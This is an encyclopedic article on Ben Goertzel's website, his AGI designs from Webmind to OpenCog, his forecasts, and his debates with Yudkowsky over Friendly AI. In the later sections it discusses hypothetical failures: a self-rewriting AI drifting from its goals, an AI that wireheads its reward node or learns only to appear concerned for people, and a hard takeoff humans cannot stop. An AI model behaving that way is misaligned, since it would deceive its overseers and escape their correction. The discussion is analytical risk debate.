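# Ben Goertzel's website goertzel.org and its writings on AGI, Friendly AI and Cosmism

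## What goertzel.org is and how it changed after 1995

Goertzel.org is the personal website of Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence". It holds essays, papers, parts of books, an online journal he edited and several versions of his CV. Some of the essays are among the earliest published replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and later researchers cited the copies on the site.

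Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989, then taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. In 1997 he started an AI company, Intelligenesis, which became Webmind and closed in 2001. He kept trying to build a thinking machine at its successor, Novamente, and from 2008 in the open-source project OpenCog. In a CV uploaded in May 2021, he also lists five years as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia. Since 2017 he has run SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services. He puts his publications at 16 books and about 150 scientific papers.

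Several terms recur in his writing and the replies to it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can learn and reason across the range of tasks that humans can, rather than at a single task such as chess. The definition in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), also covers tasks that are new to the machine. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines pass human intelligence and technology begins to change faster than people can follow or predict. In a hard takeoff, an AI that improves its own code goes from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence in a very short time. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that a sudden jump could also come from a conceptual breakthrough that lets AGI run on far less hardware, or from AGIs that design ever faster hardware.

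Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's proposal to build an AI whose top goal is to be good to humans and which keeps that goal as it rewrites itself. He worked on it at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes transhumanism as a "loosely defined movement" concerned with using technology to enhance the human condition and the human body, for example by greatly extending healthy life.

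Goertzel says he spread the term AGI but did not coin it. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Springer published the book under that title in 2005. Goertzel later found out that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

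The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built good systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that acts as if it has a mind really has one. He also had doubts about "general", since no real system will ever be equally good at everything. The change of name was only half complete in his CV of about 2002, which lists a book in preparation called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

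Most of the site's pages are undated and have to be ordered by clues inside them, such as the latest year in a list of papers, Goertzel's current job, or a link to something dated. The clues sometimes conflict. In his post on the term AGI, Goertzel writes that he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference, in 2010. In a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he places the meeting at the 2009 conference in Washington, and the 2021 CV confirms that the second conference took place there in March 2009. *Books* lists *The Evidence for Psi* under 2018, four years later than the CV does. One outside copy of the site exists, a zipped file in the September 11 Digital Archive, an online collection about the 2001 attacks, but the archive's *goertzel.org* record gives neither a date nor a source for it. Any date drawn from the site is therefore approximate unless the page itself gives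 one.

### The hand-made pages

The oldest pages on goertzel.org are plain ones that Goertzel put online himself. On the old home page, he wrote that the site "has been around since 1995" and warned visitors to assume nothing on it was current because he updated it "infrequently and unsystematically". He called it "a bit of a mess" and said he would hire an assistant to clean it up if he ever became rich enough.

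The 1995 date is based on Goertzel's own account. He was starting a research fellowship in Perth at the time, according to a year-by-year biography he wrote. His CV from roughly 1998 to 2000 lists goertzel.org as his home page, so the address was in use by then. It is unclear whether the 1995 pages were at the same address.

The home page put information on Goertzel's books and papers first, ahead of "speculations on a variety of futuristic and philosophical topics" and some early fiction. He also put book text on the site, including the introduction to *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), in which he promises to connect his theory of mind to fractals, dreams, personality, genetic algorithms and the World Wide Web.

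The papers themselves were harder to find. Goertzel admitted on the old research page that he had been "too lazy" to link to them. He sent readers to the online journal and to his CV, which had a nearly complete list without links. A separate index does link to a few dozen papers and essays, the latest dated August 2004. Goertzel called it a "quasirandom sample" with a bias against technical papers, since he rarely took the time to convert those for the web. Someone who reads only the old site will therefore find a good deal of his philosophy and speculation but rather little of his mathematics and engineering.

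### Dynamical Psychology

The journal, *Dynamical Psychology* (*DynaPsych*), carried some of the essays on AI ethics that later drew the most attention. It succeeded a print journal, *PsychoScience*, and its first online issue, for 1994–95, consists of articles from that journal. According to a library catalogue, *DynaPsych* came out irregularly and ended with the 2014–15 issue.

Dynamical Psychology was about the mind as a complex, changing system, a subject Goertzel interpreted broadly. Its contents page covers 1994–95 to 2002 and includes an article by the physicist David Bohm on how the mental relates to the physical, work on schizophrenia in families, a chaos-theory account of post-traumatic stress disorder, and a special section on psi, meaning claimed abilities such as telepathy and precognition. Goertzel wrote 11 of the 45 individually listed pieces, including three of the five for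 2002. One of those three was "Thoughts on AI Morality", among his replies to Yudkowsky. The journal's folder on the site also holds essays from 2004 that the contents page omits, including a long one on what he called Transcension.

Goertzel was DynaPsych's chief editor and a frequent author, so his papers there appeared in his own journal on his own website. This affects how much weight a citation to them can bear. However, an outside publisher, Hampton Press, released the journal's contents up to early 1997 as a book, *Mind in Time*, which Goertzel edited with the psychologist Allan Combs and Mark Germine. The book does not include the AI essays, which came later.

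### Newspaper essays and the essay index

Goertzel also wrote for newspaper readers. In the CV of about 2002, he says he had been publishing articles since early 1999, mostly in the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and that English versions of most of them were in the site's "benzine" folder. He lists 20 pieces from April 2000 to January 2002. Several are profiles, including those of the computer designer Danny Hillis and Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains whom Goertzel calls a "pessimistic visionary". Others deal with genetics, string theory and Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* One, from April 2001, is about taking a technology company into bankruptcy, which he had just done with Webmind.

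Transhumanism was already a subject on the site. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) introduced German readers to the Extropians, a group of futurists centred in California who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible. In the subtitle, he asks whether high technology and libertarian politics could together lead to "a Transhuman Golden Age".

A later index gathers essays under the heading "2005–2007". In *Essays*, Goertzel uses "essay" for any informal nonfiction, from "poetic wild-ass speculations" to almost academic pieces, and says that the list is neither complete nor a selection of his best. The list opens with a dozen entries of futurist philosophy, on the Singularity, AI morality and the World Wide Web as a global brain. It then covers artificial intelligence, philosophy, physics, biology and economics, in that order.

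The heading is a poor guide to when he wrote the essays. The list includes "Thoughts on AI Morality", from 2002, and the Transcension essay, from 2004. Goertzel kept older work online even after he had lost faith in it. He noted beside "On the Algebraic Structure of Consciousness", published in DynaPsych in 1996, that he now thought its ideas "largely nonsense", though someone might still get some value out of them.

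He also promised on this page to post what he had written in 2008 and 2009 "eventually". The index still stops at 2007.

### The WordPress site

Goertzel later rebuilt the site with the blogging software WordPress. On one of the new pages, he directs "archaeologically inclined" readers to the old essay pages, which still worked though he had not maintained them since mid-2009. The rebuilt site was probably running by the summer of 2011. An online bibliography dates his *Who coined the term “AGI”?* to 28 August of that year, and he marked the new site's short professional biography as current in mid-2011.

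The site's feed, a machine-readable list of its latest posts, gives firmer dates for the years after that. In June 2026 it held ten posts, the earliest from 16 August 2015 and the latest, Goertzel's *AI for Theorem-Proving 2019* (2019), from 6 April 2019. WordPress lists only the ten latest posts by default, so the feed shows when the blogging stopped but not when it began. Six of the posts date from the first eleven months, and their identifiers point to a "wp" subdomain, a separate section of the site's address. The identifiers of the other four, from December 2017 on, use the main domain. Goertzel thus seems to have built the new site alongside the old one and moved it to the main domain between July 2016 and the end of 2017.

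The posts vary in subject and form, and include a surrealist poem. Goertzel welcomed the founding of OpenAI in December 2015 and commented a month later on DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In December 2017 he reported that SingularityNET had sold out its public offering of digital tokens in about a minute, bringing the total raised to $36 million. A long post from June 2018 explains which software ran the robot Sophia during its public appearances.

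Goertzel's description of his own work changed over the same years. In the 1990s he presented his AI work as part of complexity science, but by 2021 he was presenting most of his other work in relation to AGI. In the CV of 1998–2000, he gave his central concern as complex, self-organizing computational systems and their relation to natural and artificial intelligence. The CV from about 2002 lists AGI twelfth among 18 research interests, well below gene expression data and the prediction of stock indices, possibly because he was looking for a job at the time. By his years in Hong Kong, he was telling visitors that he was focused on creating "benevolent superhuman" AGI. The 2021 CV opens with his posts at SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial General Intelligence Society.

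### Blogs, H+ Magazine and a newsletter

Goertzel added less to the site partly because he was writing elsewhere. By his account, he started his blog, *The Multiverse According to Ben*, in 2005, and that December he complained there about how hard it is to explain mathematical methods to biologists (Goertzel, 2005). From 2009 he published many of his nontechnical articles in the transhumanist *H+ Magazine*. The Cosmist Manifesto, his statement of a practical philosophy for an age of advanced technology, had its own blog, where he posted *What Is Cosmism?* (Goertzel, 2009).

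For a while Goertzel used his blog for announcements and goertzel.org for storage. In August 2008 he posted *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, a short notice of a paper he had put on the site. The paper concerns "goal drift", in which an AI repeatedly revises its own code and ends up with different goals without anyone intending it.

Later, Goertzel's blog, *The Multiverse According to Ben*, took over some of the technical work as well. On the site's newer *Research* page, he explains that some fairly technical ideas appeared only as blog posts because a post takes less time than a paper. He adds that he never published most of his research of the past couple of decades. For his papers, he sends readers to outside databases such as Google Scholar and links directly to only a handful, chosen for a broad audience.

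The newer menu links to two blogs, *The Multiverse According to Ben* and *Eurykosmotron*. *Eurykosmotron* is a Substack newsletter, and in November 2025 its front page listed twelve posts, the oldest from October 2022. In the most recent, dated 1 October 2025, Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The post continued an exchange that he began on goertzel.org in the early 2000s.

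### The site as a source for researchers

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is a good test of what the old pages were worth to other people. Sotala worked at MIRI, the institute that Goertzel had often criticized, and the survey covers proposals from across the field. In a correction to their reference list, Sotala and Yampolskiy give eleven works by Goertzel, some with co-authors. Five of them have addresses on goertzel.org:

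- "Thoughts on AI Morality" (2002)
- "Encouraging a Positive Transcension" (2004)
- "Growth, Choice and Joy" (2004)
- a 2006 paper on the limits that the world's complexity places on "AI friendliness"
- "GOLEM" (2010), a design for an AI that improves itself while keeping its goals

Of the other six, one is a post on his blog, one is on OpenCog's wiki, and four appeared in journals or conference proceedings, three of them in 2012. The references therefore shift as his writing did, from the personal site to the blog and more formal outlets. But the site was the source for his early views on AI ethics, and the citations to it depended on Goertzel leaving the old pages in place when he rebuilt it.

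The survey cites the first three essays as publications in *Dynamical Psychology*, but the references don't show that the essays' author also edited the journal. Citing by web address can also introduce errors, as in the corrected address for "Thoughts on AI Morality", which is missing a "w" from "www".

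## The designs for a thinking machine

Goertzel's essays on AI ethics rest on a theory of mind that he developed as an academic in the 1990s and then spent decades trying to turn into software. He calls it the psynet model. Webmind was the first large program based on it, followed by Novamente, OpenCog and OpenCog's successor, Hyperon.

### The psynet model

Goertzel thinks of a mind as a way of organizing patterns, so a computer could have one just as a brain does. Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. He then describes the kind of system that he thinks could have it. It consists of a huge number of small agents and works roughly like this:

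1. Agents look for patterns, both in the outside world and in one another.
2. An agent that finds a pattern creates a new agent to represent it. Other agents can then look for patterns in the new one.
3. Agents pass attention to related agents, so an active idea makes its neighbours more active.
4. Some groups of agents keep re-creating one another. In the simplest case, A produces B and B produces A. Single agents vanish quickly but the group lasts, and Goertzel identifies thoughts and feelings with groups of this kind.
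5. The mind deletes the agents that prove least useful, because otherwise their number would explode.

This deletion is also why a mind has to reason. A person may know that birds fly but have forgotten nearly every time they saw one fly. Goertzel's example of reasoning is "Birds fly, flying objects can fall, so birds can fall." A mind that remembered enough birds falling could answer from memory, without the inference.

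Goertzel expects a dual network to emerge from all this activity, in which the same elements form both a hierarchy and a web of associations. For example, an agent compares what the mind knows about cats and dogs, finds that both eat, breathe and move about, and creates the concept "animal" for what they share. "Animal" goes above "cat" and "dog" in the hierarchy because it is more abstract. A sideways link joins "cat" to "dog", and each has other associations, such as "mouse" or "leash".

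In his essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) writes that the part of a mind dealing with an abstract concept will probably have a lot of control over the parts dealing with the narrower concepts below it. The "animal" part would therefore largely control the "cat" and "dog" parts. If something rustles in a hedge, the "animal" part might make both search for evidence. Goertzel later applied the same idea to an AI's values, and his main objection to Friendly AI depends on it.

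The associative and hierarchical halves of the network can conflict. "Bat" has an obvious association with "bird", but it belongs under "mammal" in the hierarchy. Goertzel writes in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* that a mind may suppress a move that would improve one half but damage the other.

He admits in the same essay that nobody had demonstrated the model "in any specific and definitive way", though he considers it consistent with everything known about the mind. This consistency is weaker support than it sounds, because hierarchies and associations are common in theories of perception and memory, and it is hard to think of an experimental result that the psynet model would rule out.

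In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) says he struggled for years to turn the model into a fully rigorous mathematical theory, and failed: "Either I, or modern mathematics, just wasn't up to it." He was left with a conceptual framework from which he says he mostly learned how not to build a thinking machine.

### The World Wide Brain

Goertzel wanted to apply the framework first to the Internet. *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, which he also calls "WorldWideBrain", promises a public prototype in mid-1997, so he probably wrote it in 1996 or early 1997. In it, he compares the Net to a very young child's mind and expects it to grow into a largely autonomous intelligence over the next couple of decades. People would at first interact with this mind from the outside, through their computers, and later most of them would become part of it.

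His argument was mainly about computing power. No single computer of the time came close to a human brain, but all the computers on the Web together might. He thought a purpose-built supercomputer would be a mistake because it would be out of date on completion, whereas the Web was constantly being upgraded. If a team spent three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips of 1996, and chip speed doubled every 18 months, the finished machine would match only 25,000 of the best chips of 1999.

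The psynet model was meant to organize the connected computers, because connecting them would not by itself produce a thinking machine, just as connecting bits of cortex at random would not produce a brain. In Goertzel's WebMind design, each web page and each pattern among pages would be an agent. A new page would move around the network until it found its natural neighbours. Activity would then spread from it along weighted links, and the most active pages would search for new links. Categories of pages, and categories of categories, would form the hierarchy.

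The Web did turn out to be crucial to AI, but mostly as a source of text for training the large models of 2026. Those models run in data centres full of specialized chips, which is closer to the supercomputer that Goertzel advised against. He was right that chips go out of date quickly, but a company with enough money can keep installing new ones.

### Webmind, 1997–2001

Webmind was supposed to start the process. Goertzel believed that a program able to read the Internet, understand much of it and write new information back could shift the whole Net into a different state. He had built a small prototype in the programming language Haskell in 1994, but it did little except use up the computer's memory.

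In 1997 Goertzel moved back to the United States to work with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who had come across his fiction and his global brain article online. In early 1998 her family provided enough seed money for a few months. To pay for the thinking machine, the six founders planned to use parts of it to predict financial markets. Analysts who read the news usually worked separately from those who studied the numbers, and Pazer wanted software that did both.

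The company came close to bankruptcy several times. A *Wall Street Journal* column brought in money from wealthy readers, and then a friend's loan kept the company going until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive and invested his own money. Goertzel names many of the backers but doesn't say how much they spent in total. He says the company had 130 people at one point, 60 of them in Brazil.

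Goertzel says the Market Predictor did well in testing but was nearly impossible to sell because so many frauds and self-deceivers had offered the same thing. The company then tried a program for sorting documents into categories. He claims it was 98% accurate, against 40–60% for competing products, but it won few customers. These figures come from an essay that Goertzel, a founder of the company, wrote a week after it closed.

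The thinking machine, called the AI Engine, reached version 0.5 at the start of 2001. It had over 750,000 lines of Java code, with separate modules for reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and feelings and goals. Goertzel called it three-quarters finished. He planned to teach it like a child, in a simple world made of computer files, where it would understand "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving a file between directories. The teaching never worked, because the engine was hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and at that speed the team couldn't run enough experiments to find good values.

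Meanwhile, Webmind ran out of money. An overseas media company had agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest, but pulled out after eight months of negotiation. Part of a replacement funding round then fell through when an investor became involved in a minor scandal. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. The Brazilian programmers, who had heard little about the crisis, learned by email that it was their last day.

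Goertzel blames bad luck, poor marketing and the collapse of the technology market. All three seem real, but given the state of the engine, another round of funding probably would not have produced a thinking machine. In *Webmind*, written the same month, Goertzel expected to finish the first version within 9 to 24 months of finding new money and to hold "moderately intelligent conversations" with it in 2002. He also acknowledges there that the team had not tested all the engine's processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. The full design never ran properly, so Webmind is poor evidence for or against the psynet model.

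### From "Real AI" to "AGI"

Goertzel changed his vocabulary as the project moved from Webmind to Novamente. In April 2001 he was still writing "Real AI", by which he meant programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy. By May 2002 he was using "AGI" throughout, and he cited a paper that called Novamente "An Artificial General Intelligence in the Making", though the address of the website hosting the paper still contained "realai".

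The dates fit Goertzel's recollection that Shane Legg suggested the term, though Mark Gubrud used it first. It seems that Legg reinvented the term and Goertzel's circle popularized it. In a paper on the ethics of AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky call AGI the "emerging term of art" for "real" AI and cite the book Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.

### Novamente and OpenCog

Novamente and OpenCog kept Webmind's method of storing knowledge as a network of nodes and links. A node can represent a thing, a category or a procedure. A link represents a relationship between nodes, such as one being a kind of the other. Goertzel shows how Webmind would store "John gives the book to Mary". A "give" link connects John, Mary and one particular book, and an "inheritance" link connects that book to the category of books. Each statement has two numbers, which presumably measure how far it holds and how much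 evidence supports it.

Goertzel explains that a concept in Novamente is usually a fuzzy set of many nodes and links, plus the activity they set off across the system. A programmer could not find the system's idea of human happiness, for example, by looking up a single node.

Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) are the part of OpenCog that reasons with this store. Goertzel and three colleagues published a book on the method in 2008, and *Intensional Inheritance Between Concepts* (2025) still cites it. A PLN statement has a strength, which works like a probability, and a confidence, which depends on the amount of evidence. The basic rule of deduction combines "A is B" with "B is C" to estimate "A is C":

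s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the share of As that are Bs, and s(B) is the share of all things that are Bs. To illustrate the inference about birds with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of birds fly, 80% of flying things can fall, 20% of all things fly and 50% of all things can fall.

- Birds that fly contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- For birds that don't fly, the system needs the rate at which non-flying things can fall, which is (0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.425. These birds contribute 0.1 × 0.425, or about 0.04.
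- The strength of "birds can fall" is the sum, about 0.76.

The rule assumes that flying birds fall as often as other flying things, and that flightless birds fall as often as other things that don't fly, so its estimate can be badly wrong where birds are unusual. But the rule lets the system reach a usable conclusion without any memory of a bird falling.

Logic of this kind permits far too many inferences from a large store to try them all. This is one reason to run several learning methods on the same store. In Webmind, as Goertzel describes it, a process resembling a neural network found loose associations that guided the reasoning process's search. Simulated evolution generated new concepts, and the reasoning process evaluated them. Each method could use the others' results directly because they all read and wrote the same nodes and links.

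Goertzel also doubts that anyone can build the parts separately and join them afterwards. In an interview with Nason, in *Ben Goertzel*, he rejects Marvin Minsky and Danny Hillis's view that intelligence is a lot of little things that researchers can solve one by one. The drawback of his own approach, in which every part depends on every other, had already appeared at Webmind. It is hard to tell which part is at fault, and the system may do nothing very impressive until all the parts work.

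### What the systems did

While Goertzel was at Novamente, he gave a 2009 talk whose title listed virtual pets first among the "pathways" to AGI, according to The New Atlantis (2009). IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) reports from one of his talks that he saw virtual worlds as incubators for young AI systems, which could learn there without the constant trouble of physical sensors and motors. Goertzel (2011) says in an interview on his blog that he and his colleagues had sold a few products some years earlier "without dramatic success", including ArrayGenius from his bioinformatics company, Biomind.

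OpenCog centred on a design called CogPrime. In December 2015, seven years into the project, Goertzel called it very promising but early-stage, hard to use and without "any great demos". In 2016 Han, a robot made by Hanson Robotics, used PLN to do some simple logical reasoning. Goertzel later called the logic "trivial" and said the exercise was mostly a test of getting the systems to work together.

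Sophia, the company's best-known robot, became a citizen of Saudi Arabia in 2017, and many people took her to be far more intelligent than she was. In June 2018 Goertzel explained that three different systems had controlled her:

- a script editor, for speeches written in advance and some media interviews
- a chatbot, which chose from a large set of template answers and sometimes took a reply from an online source or generated one at random
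- OpenCog, still mostly at the research stage

Most of her public appearances used one of the first two, but OpenCog ran her dialogue at the 2016 AGI conference, largely with statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels. It also controlled her in a 2018 study of robots as meditation guides, which Goertzel called "not a highly sophisticated use". He reported that OpenCog had recently become stable enough to control the robots in real time, "after years of effort". This is a useful engineering result, but it is little evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Goertzel is frank about all this in the post, though he published it after the publicity.

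### The forecasts

Goertzel's forecasts for technology in general and for his own project, Webmind, don't fit together well. In May 2002 he wrote that if current trends in technology continued, "some sort of technological Singularity" would come around 2040–2060. This was a hedged extrapolation from progress in many fields. But in April 2001 he had expected Webmind to be rewriting its own code a couple of years after the first version was ready, and superhuman intelligence to follow within years of that.

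The shorter timescale reappears in "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", the title of a 2006 talk and of an essay on the site. According to The New Atlantis, Goertzel told the audience at the 2009 Singularity Summit that he now had only seven years left. That meant 2016, which passed without a Singularity. At the end of 2014 he reused most of the title for a book of older essays, which he announced in *Happy Newtonmas fellow humans…*.

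The condition in the title makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, because it doesn't specify how much effort is needed. Goertzel could reply that nobody really tried, and he did spend most of those years short of money. He wrote in December 2017, after SingularityNET's token sale, that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". His forecasts for Webmind are a better guide because they depended only on finding new money, and they were far too optimistic about his own design.

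The 2040–2060 range has held up better and may now be too late. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that an expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. The panel defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports some experts' view that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research. Goertzel described a similar feedback loop in 2001. Recent progress favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated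 it.

Goertzel was much further off about the method. In January 2016, after DeepMind's Go program had beaten the European champion, he guessed that deep learning was "more like 15% of the story" of human-like cognition. It is unclear what the percentage measures, but he clearly expected the everyday world to require a much richer mixture of methods than Go, and he thought OpenCog had it. The leading systems of 2026 are deep neural networks. Todd lists four drivers of their progress, two that train a network (pretraining and reinforcement learning) and two that get more out of a trained one (more computation when answering and software that lets models act as agents).

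A weaker version of his claim has some merit. As he pointed out, DeepMind's program combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, and today's agents also rely on ordinary software around the network. But none of the four drivers is a hand-designed store of nodes and links with a logic to reason over it. Most of the progress has come from deep learning, and his forecast of 15% was far too low.

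Goertzel's recent technical work gives neural networks a larger part but still combines them with other methods. He and a dozen colleagues presented OpenCog Hyperon in a 2023 preprint as a framework for AGI "at the human level and beyond". In 2024 he proposed a "potential cognitive kernel" for it based on predictive coding, in which a network learns by correcting its own local predictions. The word "potential" suggests that Hyperon's central learning method was still undecided at the end of 2024. *ActPC-Geom* (2025), which cites both the preprint and the 2024 proposal, proposes a faster form of predictive coding that combines neural and symbolic learning. These papers describe designs and do not provide the great demos that OpenCog lacked in 2015.

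## Goertzel's replies to Friendly AI and to the claim that AGI would end humanity

Goertzel admired Yudkowsky's early writing on AI, although the two went on to have a long argument. His endorsement appears before the preface to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length account of how to build a benevolent AI, and calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". They had known each other since the late 1990s. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build his own AGI.

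Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a measure would fail as the AI improved. In Goertzel's summary of the design, every other goal serves the top one, "be good to humans". The AI keeps itself running, for example, because it can't help anyone once it stops. Programmers teach it what counts as friendly and keep it off the Internet until it understands. When it rewrites its own code, it chooses changes that make it friendlier, which should preserve the top goal.

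### The argument of 2002

Goertzel thought the goal would not last. In "Thoughts on AI Morality", Goertzel (2002) distinguishes basic values, which are very general, from the derived values that apply them to particular cases. Nearly all humans value human life, for instance, but they draw opposite conclusions from it about capital punishment. His argument against Yudkowsky goes roughly like this:

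1. A self-organizing mind that can edit its own code can delete or reinterpret any rule its programmers put in.
2. Minds tend toward a dual network, in which abstract elements control more concrete ones. Repeated self-modification will push an AI's values into this form.
3. "Be good to humans" is a concrete value, and an unnatural one for a mind very unlike ours.
4. An AI that starts with this value at the top is therefore almost certain to go through "a total upheaval of the value hierarchy".

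An AI with abstract values at the top would have a better chance of keeping them, and it could learn kindness to humans as a derived value.

The argument depends on the second premise, which Goertzel admits is only a hypothesis. He also says nobody had the mathematics to estimate how likely Yudkowsky's design was to fail, though he felt intuitively that the probability was "extremely high".

### Easy and Hard values

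Goertzel grouped the basic values he wanted an AGI to have by how easy he thought they would be to program. The Easy values are creating new patterns, keeping patterns diverse, preserving old patterns that have proved valuable, and staying healthy. A program can measure all of these mathematically. The Hard values are preserving life, making other intelligent or living beings happy, and valuing human happiness and existence.

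The list includes health because Goertzel's team found that an early system had to know immediately that using up all its memory was bad, without first reasoning about what was good for the universe. Goertzel thought a mature AGI might not need a basic drive to preserve itself.

Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals, and the system's simplest goal was to increase the node's satisfaction. The team wired the node to respond to new, diverse and preserved patterns. The Hard values were more difficult to wire in, because a young AI has no concept of life or happiness to connect to the node. Once the AI has formed such a concept, a programmer would struggle to find it, and the system might later undo the connection.

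Goertzel therefore wanted to teach the Hard values. Human teachers would directly increase the system's pleasure when it was among living things or happy people. The system would need sight and hearing good enough to recognize them. Novamente had neither, and he put off that work for at least a couple of years.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it has two weaknesses. Teachers can reward only what looks to them like concern for people, so the AI may learn only to appear concerned. An AI that edits its own code could also turn the PleasureNode up to its maximum and ignore everything else. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* discusses this second failure, known as wireheading.

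### One round of self-rewriting

An invented example makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that two AIs rewrite their code to save memory, replacing narrow concepts with broader ones.

The first AI has "be good to humans" as its top goal. On Goertzel's account, the rewrite might merge "humans" into "complex systems", so that humans become one case among many. Yudkowsky would expect the AI to examine the rewrite first, see that its successor would care less about humans, and reject the rewrite. Much depends on how well the AI can predict the effects of a change. If it predicts them well, it can preserve even a concrete goal; otherwise, its values may shift without its choosing to change them.

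The second AI has the Easy values at the top and kindness to humans below them. The rewrite does not change "create new patterns" and "preserve valuable old patterns" because they are already very broad. But the AI may then find that simulations produce more new patterns than people do, and that a detailed recording preserves humanity well enough. It would then have no further use for humans, even though it had kept its abstract values.

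Goertzel relies on the Hard values to prevent this, but by his own argument they are less stable than the Easy ones. He says they have "at least a prayer of survival". So even if he is right about which values last, his design gives the least protection to the values people most need an AGI to keep.

Yudkowsky (2002) raised a different objection in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, which he posted to the futurist mailing list SL4 on 6 May. He thought Goertzel had confused a hierarchy of categories with a hierarchy of events. A chair is a kind of furniture, so "furniture" is the more abstract category. When someone fetches a chair to reach a shelf, reaching the shelf is the higher goal, but a chair is not a kind of shelf-reaching. He added that goals usually involve "basic-level" categories of middling abstraction, such as "chair", since people can picture a chair but not furniture in general.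 He thought much of friendliness consisted of concepts like this, and that more abstract ones would also hold if the AI kept getting feedback and could connect them to concrete cases.

The objection to Goertzel's second premise is good, because the premise requires the two hierarchies to correspond and he offers little reason to think they do. However, Yudkowsky was too optimistic about his own approach. He saw "no great difficulty" in stabilizing a friendly goal system, but by 2025 he was arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Goertzel became more optimistic, and by 2026 he wanted compassion among an AGI's top-level goals and thought it would probably last. That position is closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 design than to Goertzel's own 2002 design.

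### The Scary Idea

The two camps worked together for a while. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Novamente provided the first money for OpenCog, and Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership the connection weakened, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. He gave this account in an October 2010 blog post, which IEET also published. In 2025 he dated the job to the "early aughts", but the 2010 account is probably right because it fits the date of OpenCog's founding.

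The post was about what Goertzel called the Scary Idea, the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. Commenters on his blog had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty that it was safe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from four premises.

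| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but high intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose respect for them. | Human value has always changed and is "fairly robust". |
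| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. |
| A hard takeoff will probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design. | The odds are unknown and depend on the AGI's features. |

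Goertzel grants that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises. He also doubts that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof applies to a mathematical model, physicists may revise the laws that connect the model to a real computer, and nobody knows how to define "safety" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He thought his own GOLEM design came closest, but it needed far too much computing power.

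His answer to the second premise is the weakest. Human values have changed a great deal, but always among people with the same basic biology. He made this point himself in 2002, when he argued that we can't expect an AGI built on different principles to arrive at our moral rules unaided. He has since moved toward his opponents on the third premise. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the interviewer Liron Shapira, he predicted human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in its capability 6 to 12 months later. He and his opponents now disagree mainly about whether the AGI would have good values by then.

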